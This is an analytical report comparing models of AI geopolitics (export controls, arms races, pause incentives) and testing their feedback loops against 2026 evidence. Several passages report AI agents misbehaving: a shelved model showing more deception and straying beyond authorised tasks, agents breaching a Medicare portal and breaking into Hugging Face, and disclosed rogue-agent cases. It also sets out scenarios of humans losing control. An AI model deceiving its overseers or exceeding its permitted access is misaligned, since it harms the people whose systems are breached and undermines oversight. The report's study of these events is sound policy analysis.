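*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) examines what a country needs to build and run advanced AI without depending on others. Its diagram groups server cabinets into data centres and adds up the data centres to get a national total. Each input, such as chips, electricity, water or skilled workers, has a *growth and underinvestment* structure. Growing use of AI creates a shortage of the input, the shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity allows further growth. But capacity takes time to build, and a shortage that lasts too long destroys the demand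 that would have justified the investment.

The inputs have different delays, so a country can have plenty of one and still be held back by another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has chips for 100 units of computing but electricity for only 60. If US controls take away 10 units' worth of chips, China still runs 60. If a shortage of electrical transformers takes away 10 units' worth of electricity, China runs 50. In the export-control example, the link from controls to capability would therefore be close to zero until China had connected more power, which the four-node diagram can't show.

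A second copy of the same diagram represents a rival country. Each country can build up its own inputs or degrade the other's through economic pressure, cyberattacks or even missiles. Clancy and Naugle point out that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026.

The paper does not yet simulate its diagram. Its S-shaped growth curves are hypotheses about how the system will behave, and it describes the model as preliminary. The supplement contains one numerical check, which compares calculated and reported training times for AI models published since 2024 whose developers disclosed enough detail. The estimates ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported figure, with a median of 0.96. This is decent support for the paper's method of converting chips into computing power, but it doesn't test any of the loops.

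Some of the other numbers need work before a simulation can use them. The supplement assumes a gap of 10 per cent between theoretical and delivered computing, because memory can't keep up with the processors. It isn't clear whether this means that 10 per cent of the theoretical computing is lost or that only 10 per cent is delivered, and the amount delivered differs ninefold between the two readings. The worked example leaves the gap out, so it doesn't show which reading is right.

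The growth rates are even less certain. Clancy and Naugle calculate from the median of a broad sample of AI models that training a new model took 1.35 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2024. They also cite an estimate of 2.4 to 3 times a year, based on hardware purchases. Over five years, the first rate multiplies the requirement by 4.5 and the second by 80 to 243. A country that could easily keep up at the first rate might drop out of the race at the second.

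### What the omission of algorithmic progress does

The diagram assumes that a country's AI power depends on its total zettaFLOPS, a measure of how many calculations its chips can perform per second. Clancy and Naugle also propose other measures, such as the country's number of frontier models. They acknowledge as a limitation that the model leaves out improvements in training efficiency.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The largest model in Clancy and Naugle's data for 2025 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

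Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the gain at roughly 3 to 4 times a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about 6 times. At such rates, a modest lead in algorithms can outweigh a large lead in chips. The table uses an invented starting ratio, in which the United States has three times as much computing as China. Each entry multiplies computing by efficiency.

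| Lead in algorithms | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | US ahead 3 to 1 | US ahead 3 to 1 |
| China by six months | US ahead 1.7 to 1 | US ahead 1.2 to 1 |
| China by one year | Level | China ahead 2 to 1 |
| US by one year | US ahead 9 to 1 | US ahead 18 to 1 |

Clancy and Naugle's measure would give 3 to 1 in every row. The calculation is rough because it treats efficiency and chips as interchangeable at any scale.

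Algorithms change the diagram's loops, so multiplying the zettaFLOPS by an efficiency factor would only partly repair it. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If developers use computing to find better algorithms, and those algorithms make the same chips more productive, they create a reinforcing loop that the diagram lacks. The diagram also lacks a balancing loop, which arises because a country that is further ahead has more algorithms for others to copy. Algorithms also change how a country can hurt a rival, since a spy can take them without touching a data centre and the owner keeps them even if a missile destroys it.

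Total computing capacity is a coarse measure even of hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. A country could therefore have a large total capacity and no frontier model.

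### From public anger to regulation

Clancy and Naugle mention local resentment of data centres only as something a rival could inflame. The AI Safety Camp team puts public opinion at the centre of its main model. In the model's balancing loop, more capable AI causes more harm, harm creates public grievance, grievance leads to regulation, and regulation slows AI. Two reinforcing loops work against this, one in which AI speeds up AI research and another in which a growing industry can pay for more lobbying. Better AI also helps safety research, and one of the team's main questions is whether safety research can keep pace.

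The team began with short causal stories in plain English, looked for research that supported or contradicted them, and then built the simulation. They included a node only if it helped complete a feedback loop in one of the stories. Users can change selected settings, and the team hopes that activists and policymakers will try out their own beliefs.

On the model's scales from 0 to 1, every quantity changes continuously. Public scandals don't happen that way, so the model replaces them with a steady "incident rate". This can change the result. Suppose that a major incident every four years adds 0.8 to public grievance, and that half of the grievance fades each year. In the long run, grievance jumps to 0.85 after each incident and then falls to 0.43, 0.21 and 0.11. If the same harm arrives evenly, at 0.2 a year, grievance stays at 0.4. The average is 0.4 in both cases. But if politicians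 act only when grievance passes 0.5, they act after every incident in the first case and never in the second. (These numbers are invented, like the ones in the next example.)

The team's main finding is that pressure for regulation weakens and is delayed at every step between an advance in AI and a new rule. Somebody has to notice the harm, the public has to hear about it, voters have to press politicians, and politicians have to agree on a law. If there are five steps, and each passes on 70 per cent of the pressure after six months, 17 per cent arrives after two and a half years. Removing one step raises this to 24 per cent and saves six months. The team therefore thinks a modest transparency law could matter a lot if it helped governments respond faster to incidents. Some steps could instead amplify the pressure, for example if the public overreacts or politicians act before voters ask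 them to.

Pressure plausibly weakens along long paths, but how much it weakens depends on how the modeller draws the path. If an analyst splits one of the five steps in two and gives each half the usual 70 per cent, the pressure that reaches the end drops from 17 to 12 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed. The team has left for later the sensitivity analysis that would show whether its conclusions hold under different modelling choices.

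Meanwhile, the team relies on its own judgement of what is plausible and reconsiders the model's logic when an outcome seems unbelievable. This catches mistakes, but it means that a believable outcome is no longer evidence for the model. It could also remove results that are surprising but correct. A team that worked this way might have "corrected" the Cook County jail model, in which releasing more people on bond increased the number of people in the system.

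Critics of system dynamics object that putting precise numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. The team replies that being specific is different from being confident. It discovered unnoticed assumptions while choosing numbers, so its list of known unknowns grew as the model developed. This is plausible for the people who built the model, but a user who moves a slider and watches a curve change has not been through that process and sees no margin of error. The team's reply will be stronger once it has done a sensitivity analysis, which would supply that margin.

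### Export controls in three equations

Another model, published in 2025, returns to the subject of the export-control example. It has three equations:

change in controls = a(split) − b(investment)

change in investment = c(controls) − d × investment²

change in split = e(controls, investment)

"Controls" is the severity of US export controls, "investment" is Chinese investment in domestic technology, and "split" is how far the world has divided into separate technology regimes. The constant d in the second equation makes investment increasingly costly. The letters a, b, c and e are functions, such as the rate at which controls raise Chinese investment.

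The mathematical appendix describes these functions in words but gives no formulas and no value for d. It doesn't even specify whether a deeper split makes Washington tighten or loosen the controls, so the equations contain little more information than a causal-loop diagram with some signs missing.

The model's results depend heavily on the missing functions. Suppose that the split stays constant, so that a(split) is always 0.5, and that b(investment) is *b* times investment, c(controls) equals controls, and d is 1. Investment then settles at 0.5/*b*, and controls settle at the square of that value. Both *b* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 fit the description in the appendix, but controls settle at 0.25 in the first case and at 1, four times as severe, in the second.

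The appendix describes the term b(investment) as Chinese investment making American controls less effective, but the first equation uses it to determine how severe the controls are. The equation therefore implies that Washington relaxes its controls when they stop working, whereas in the catch-up loop it tightens them. Either reaction is possible, but they give the loop between controls and investment opposite polarities. The model needs separate nodes for how severe the controls are and how well they work.

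In the published run, the controls fluctuate, Chinese investment rises quickly and then slows, and the world gradually splits. The slowdown follows directly from the rising cost the modellers put into the second equation. The split is also nearly an assumption, because the appendix defines the function e as pushing the world towards a split.

A learning algorithm called Q-learning then adjusts both governments' strategies. It keeps a score for each possible action in each situation and updates the score after every round:

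new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the next situation − old score)

Here α sets the speed of learning and γ the weight given to future rewards. If the old score is 5, the reward 2, the best next score 6 and γ 0.9, the new score is 5.24 when α is 0.1 and 6.2 when α is 0.5. The appendix gives the permitted ranges of α and γ but not the values used, and it describes the rewards only as gains in technological leadership or economic penalties. The policy Washington learns would depend largely on how many points it gets for leadership compared with how many it loses for each billion dollars of lost sales. The method also learns by trial and error over repeated rounds, which real governments can't do with their rivalry.

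*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) also uses a system of equations, which covers countries' development, investment and market share. It runs the equations many times with random inputs, which at least shows how much the results vary under the model's assumptions.

### A race with war as the only brake

The prose argument, also from 2025, concerns superpowers that race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while no international agreement prevents dangerous development. In this argument, access to AI is the one factor that overwhelmingly decides who prevails, and once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The race then ends when the leader dominates everyone else, humans lose control of AI, or a rival that expects to lose attacks first and starts a major war. Smaller countries can do little except ally with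 a superpower and hope. If progress stalls before AI can automate research, the argument becomes much less definite.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the same three dangers. The table shows one way to draw the argument as a graph.

| Link | Sign |
|---|---|
| Leader's AI capability → speed of leader's AI research | + |
| Speed of leader's AI research → leader's AI capability | + |
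| Leader's AI capability → rivals' fear of permanent defeat | + |
| Rivals' fear → rivals' AI effort | + |
| Rivals' AI effort → speed of leader's AI research | + |
| Rivals' fear → attacks on leader's AI programme | + |
| Attacks → speed of leader's AI research | − |
| Leader's AI capability → loss of human control | + |

The first two links form a reinforcing loop, and the third, fourth and fifth complete another, in which each side speeds up because the other does. The only balancing loop runs through the attacks, so only war can slow the race in this model, and the bleak conclusion is not surprising.

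The claim that the advantage can only grow also depends on a stronger assumption than it seems to. Suppose the leader's capability is 120, the rival's is 100, and both double every year. The gap grows from 20 points to 40 and then 80, but the rival stays about three months behind. For the lead to grow in time as well as in points, better AI must raise the leader's *percentage* growth rate above the rival's. That may happen, but it doesn't follow from AI helping to build better AI alone.

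At least four balancing loops are missing from the graph.

| Missing loop | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Copying | A larger lead gives rivals more to steal or imitate, which narrows the lead |
| Physical limits | Faster growth causes shortages of chips and power, which slow growth |
| Fear of losing control | More capable AI makes governments more willing to pause together, which slows research |
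| Reassurance | Rivals' fear leads the leader to limit what it can do with its AI, which reduces their fear |

The argument deliberately considers a world without coordination. Copying and physical limits require no agreement between governments, so they belong in the graph even under that premise. The fear of losing control can be left out, but because the argument assumes there is no coordination, it can't show that coordination would fail.

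*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a pause can be in a country's own interest, depending mainly on how damaging a loss of control would be. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 points to a country, losing it is worth −60, and a joint pause is worth 0. If both countries race, there is a 20 per cent chance that humans lose control, and otherwise each country is equally likely to win. If only one races, there is a 10 per cent chance that it loses control, and otherwise it wins. A loss of control is worth −L points to each country.

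| Cost of losing control (L) | Racing together, 16 − 0.2L | Racing alone, 90 − 0.1L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +6 | +85 | Both prefer a race to a joint pause |
| 500 | −84 | +40 | Both prefer a joint pause, but each gains by breaking it |
| 1,000 | −184 | −10 | Neither gains by breaking a joint pause |

In the middle row, a pause would need strict verification, and in the last row self-interest could sustain it. So if governments come to see loss of control as more harmful while AI improves, the race may weaken itself. The paper presents indicators that this perceived harm is growing.

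*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with the reassurance loop by considering how a leading country, most likely the United States, could convince others that it won't use powerful AI against their sovereignty. The options include rules that require AI models to respect sovereignty, hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and legal limits on the power to go to war. These measures can act as a brake only if rivals can see and believe them.

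### Five answers to one question

The fifth model is an informal web page about semiconductors that lists three reinforcing and three balancing loops. One reinforcing loop is the catch-up loop, described here as having "no natural ceiling". The page also estimates how long it would take to relieve shortages: 3 to 7 years for refining chip materials, 5 to 12 for substitutes, and 3 to 5 for new chip factories, plus at least five more for an American grid connection. It gives no sources for these delays, although its conclusions depend on them.

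For example, it claims that a loop of Chinese restrictions on materials can run several times before new Western refineries bring relief. But that loop includes production returning to the West, which also takes years. The claim holds only if Beijing reacts to plans for new plants before they are built.

The last column of the table compares how the five models would answer the question from the export-control example.

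| Model | Main feedback | Numbers | Checks so far | If Washington tightens chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy and Naugle | Shortages and investment, with a rival that degrades inputs | Estimates for hardware, none for the strength of loops | Training times of recent models | China slows if chips are its scarcest input |
| AI Safety Camp | Harm, grievance and regulation against faster research and lobbying | 0–1 scales | The team's sense of what is plausible | Outside its main loops |
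| Three equations | Controls, Chinese investment and a technological split | Functions described only in words in the appendix | None in the appendix | Investment rises, and the later effect on controls depends on the missing functions |
| Superintelligence race | AI speeds up AI research, and fear leads to a race or war | None | None | It matters only if it changes who leads |
| Semiconductor web page | Three reinforcing and three balancing loops | Delays without sources | None | Controls keep tightening |

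Only Clancy and Naugle's diagram has a path through which chip controls directly reduce Chinese computing. The three equations have no node for capability, and the web page lists a catch-up loop but no denial loop, so neither can show the controls working. Clancy and Naugle's diagram is also the only one with a physical unit for capability. It is therefore the best starting point for simulating export controls, though it would need to include algorithmic progress and a link through which rivals can copy that progress.

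## What the evidence says about the main feedback loops in AI geopolitics

Four feedback loops recur in scenarios of AI rivalry. Export controls push China towards self-sufficiency, which leads to tighter controls. Rivalry weakens safety precautions, which intensifies the rivalry. AI speeds up its own development. Incidents lead to rules that slow AI down, which makes the fourth loop balancing. A single loop can contain both a well-documented link and a guess. Here a link is *supported* if data show the effect and other explanations can't easily account for it, *contested* if good evidence points both ways, and *untested* if nobody has data that could settle it.

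### From export controls to Chinese chips

Spending on chip-making equipment in China grew after October 2022, as it should have if US controls raise Chinese chip investment. SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' industry association, reports spending of $49.3 billion in 2025, up from its figure of $28.3 billion for 2022. But the 2025 total was 0.5 per cent below that of 2024. TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026* (2026) gives SEMI's figures for the first quarter of 2026, when spending was 7 per cent higher than a year earlier in China and 14 per cent higher worldwide.

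Total spending is a poor measure of self-sufficiency because much of it went into plants for older kinds of chips and some of it bought foreign machines. The share of machines made in China is a better measure. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese-made machines were about 35 per cent of the tools installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. The South Korean newspaper ETNews put their share by sales value at only about 23 per cent (Lee, 2026), which suggests that Chinese factories still import the most expensive machines.

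Lee attributes the shift partly to US sanctions and partly to a worldwide shortage of equipment, which would send buyers to Chinese suppliers even without the sanctions. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) also cites the boom in AI and memory chips. The controls very probably contributed, since they made some foreign machines unavailable, but nobody has worked out how many of those ten percentage points they account for.

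Chip sales show a similar shift. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei made up no more than about half of the decline, even if differences in chip quality are ignored. Beijing caused some of Nvidia's lost sales. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

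*Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026), a legal article, concludes that export controls often boost Chinese self-reliance by accident. The figures fit that conclusion, but the controls backfire only if the catch-up path is also stronger than the denial path.

### From Chinese chips to Chinese AI

For computing power, denial still looks much stronger. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output will provide roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

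The controls also cover the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye think China probably won't have its own before 2030. Huawei plans to make up for this with larger chips, systems that connect 8,192 chips and, eventually, circuits stacked on top of one another. Nvidia will reportedly start stacking two years before Huawei. So the controls both cut off foreign chips and reduce what Chinese investment can achieve, as in the variant of the export-control example where Washington also restricts machines.

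Satellite images provide similar evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the power of one of China's largest AI data centres by counting the cooling units on its roofs, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated its computing power as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American data centre, Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much. The calculation assumes a four-month delay between a chip's sale and its use, which is also a reasonable minimum delay for this link.

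China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best publicly available proprietary models. The leading open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days before. The gap is wider in hacking ability, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails by six to seven months.

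The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan estimates that China has 21 per cent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent, according to *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li Xuanmin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

| What is compared | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips, Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | About 1/25 | Somala and Bye |
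| Horinger and Colossus 2 data centres | About 1/14 | Cottier and Bye |
| National computing capacity | A little under 1/2 | Wu, in the Global Times |
| Best open Chinese model, general ability | 3 months behind | Raschka |
| Best open Chinese model, hacking ability | 6–7 months behind | Barry |

These figures are compatible. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, so its output isn't the same as America's capacity, and Wu's estimate probably includes foreign chips and ordinary computing. Raschka can't count models that American companies haven't released, so the true gap between the best models may be larger than three months.

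Chinese companies still train their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia's chips, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Levi Li, 2026). The last two rows alone therefore don't show that the controls have failed and Chinese chips have caught up. Chinese chips can't explain most of China's progress so far. Better algorithms, copying, and foreign chips that China bought, rented or smuggled are likelier causes. Whether domestic chips can produce a frontier model is still untested.

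### Does Chinese progress bring tighter controls?

The catch-up loop closes only if Chinese progress leads Washington to tighten its controls. Liu and Lee describe progressive tightening since October 2022. But in 2025 Washington tightened controls and then moved to relax them. In April, it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, Nvidia announced that the government would grant those licences, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

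Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had argued that refusing to sell would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. On that reasoning, Chinese self-sufficiency leads to *looser* controls, the opposite sign from the export-control example. Nvidia's lobbying is another possible explanation, which would work through the missing loop discussed earlier. Either way, the link is contested, and an analyst should not give it a fixed plus sign.

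The Cold War provides a longer record. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that controls meant to be narrow kept expanding. They expanded with the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and when officials decided that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products. American domestic politics also contributed. This supports the link from perceived threat to controls, but the threat didn't have to come from Soviet progress in computing.

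The history of CoCom also gives a rough estimate of the size of the denial effect. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was not a neutral judge, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement was helping the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb the technology it obtained. Chinese companies absorb technology well, so the same leaks would probably help China more.

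China has started to build its own controls. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Retaliation is one explanation, and Liu and Lee describe earlier Chinese curbs on critical minerals as a response to American controls. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft came four years after the first American chip rules, and by early December the United States had not responded in a way that would complete a second loop.

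### Does rivalry weaken safety?

There is good evidence that competition between companies has shortened safety testing. Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days for checks that had previously taken months. The same month, OpenAI published rules that allow it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These rules resemble the written naval policy that Smith cites as direct evidence that rivals react to each other, but they only permit a reaction. They don't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a requirement for this reason.

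The best evidence against the link between competition and reduced caution is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision shows that competition does not always override caution.

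But other motives could explain the decision. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits and the aftermath of a break-in by its own agents. The delay was also short. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so the link from precautions to speed has reasonable support. In the only case with usable dates, the delay was one or two months.

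A Chinese company has also given up some capability for safety. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33. So a developer that trails the frontier can take some precautions, at least when the loss of capability is this small.

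None of this evidence isolates the effect of rivalry between countries. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and it might rush its tests just as much if China had no AI industry. There is even less evidence for the return link, in which one side's weaker precautions intensify the rivalry. Researchers would need cases in which a rival learned of a shortened test and shortened its own in response, and no published study documents such a case between American and Chinese developers.

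### When a pause pays

Game theory can at least show when the rivalry should produce restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which the previous section used to show that a pause can be in a country's own interest, derives the exact conditions. In its model, a country that races towards superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. The cost of that disaster, C, is a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. A country should pause if its rival does when

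C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × q − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e<sup>0.15/σ</sup> − 1) × q − 1

W is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), q is the country's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is high, a small gain in speed has less effect on who wins. The formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched countries.

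| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. Inspections and reassurance would matter most in this range, which is wide in the first row (1.6 to 8.9).

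A large lead changes the result. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader should then pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard shouldn't join the pause until C exceeds 3.6. If both governments put C at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing.

The model treats each country as a single player that chooses once, and its 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of researchers. Nobody knows what value of C the American or Chinese government has in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* infers from open letters, polls and new institutions that C is rising. One of its examples is President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Official concern can also fall, so the model is better for identifying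 what would make a pause stable than for predicting one.

### AI that speeds up AI

AI already helps with some AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception. A computer could score every attempt, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On broader tasks, Epoch AI (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff. The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

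Evidence supports the link from AI capability to faster AI research in areas where results are easy to check, but the link's overall strength is unknown. The rapid algorithmic progress Kaplan describes doesn't show how strong the link is, because people with more computing power could have produced much of that progress without AI's help.

The link to investment is better documented. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that coding and other agent tasks lifted Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. Companies are spending heavily to meet such demand. World sales of chip-making equipment reached a record $40.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than a year earlier, and SEMI attributes the growth to AI. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity from AI chips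 has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Investors may be responding to what they expect from AI as well as to what it can do today. If so, spending could fall even while the technology improved.

### Do national leads grow?

Raschka's figures don't show a growing time lag between American and Chinese models, which would be expected if AI's help with AI research mainly benefited the leader. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

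Three releases are too few to establish a trend, and measuring the lag at release catches it at a low point. Kimi's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its release because no better open model had appeared. Even so, a self-reinforcing American lead should have produced longer lags by now, unless the companies are hiding that lead in models they haven't released.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a small error in either rate would change that date a lot.

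Openness alone doesn't explain the small gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release, much further than Kimi. Chinese developers are evidently good at building models as well as at copying them, and published benchmarks can't separate the effects of these two skills.

Copying and falling prices could also weaken the loop by leaving leading companies with less money to invest. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that such models will turn AI into a cheap commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' margins. Lower investment might then slow everyone's progress. This balancing link is plausible but doesn't yet appear in the spending figures.

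Chip factories are harder to copy than AI models, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei's four-year lag in chips to persist. If AI research came to depend more on computing power and less on ideas that spread, the American lead in chips could begin to widen its lead in models.

### From incidents to rules

The incidents of 2026 are the first real test of the balancing loop. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part in that attack.

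| Incident | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, June | Australian government learns of it, September | 3 months |
| Medicare breach, June | Australian plans for new rules, November | 5 months |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | California sues OpenAI, 16 November | 4 months |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | US-China channel for AI incidents, September | 2 months, if there is a connection |

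California's lawsuit is the clearest case of cause and effect. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Eight other states had sued on 14 October, after Florida in June, but over a different kind of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes their claims that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

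In the Australian case, more than half of the delay passed before the government knew about the breach. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that officials heard of the June breach only in September. Faster disclosure would have removed most of that wait, which fits the AI Safety Camp team's argument for transparency laws.

Dates can also rule out a cause. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order for a voluntary system that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, so the order can't be a response to the July break-in. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. If officials acted because they feared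 what the models could do, the diagram needs an arrow straight from capability to regulation, with no incident in between.

Public pressure is the least documented step. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and another in which 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Both polls predate the 2026 incidents and they used different questions, so they cannot show that an incident changes opinion. State prosecutors brought the lawsuits, and they may have been responding to public anger or acting on their own judgement.

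A single law can also tighten some rules and delay others. An amendment to the European Union's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, banned, from 2 December, apps that create fake nude images. It also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). An analyst who counted only new prohibitions would see a balancing loop but miss that much of the same law slows it down.

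Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far produced little that could restrain anyone. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). After the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The July break-in may have helped prompt the September announcement, but such summits usually take months to prepare.

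The last link runs from rules to slower or safer AI, and the measured effects are small. Anthropic's two models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the US government forced their withdrawal. Nobody knows whether incidents have become rarer. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). That could mean that later safeguards worked, or that OpenAI hadn't yet found or disclosed more recent cases.

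### What a scenario writer may assume

The delays below come from the dated cases above where there are any, so most rest on a single example.

| Link | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| US controls → more Chinese-made chips and tools | 3 years or so | Supported, size unknown |
| US controls → less Chinese computing power | Months | Supported |
| Chinese-made chips → frontier AI in China | At least 4 months | Untested |
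| Chinese progress → tighter US controls | No regular delay | Contested |
| National rivalry → weaker precautions | Unknown | Contested |
| Weaker precautions → faster releases | 1–2 months | Supported |
| One side's weaker precautions → more rivalry | Unknown | Untested |
| AI capability → faster AI research | Unknown | Supported for measurable tasks |
| AI capability → investment → more capability | Months for chips, years for factories | Supported |
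| American lead → longer American lead | Unknown | Contested |
| Incidents → lawsuits | 4 months | Supported |
| Incidents → public pressure → binding rules | More than 5 months | Untested |
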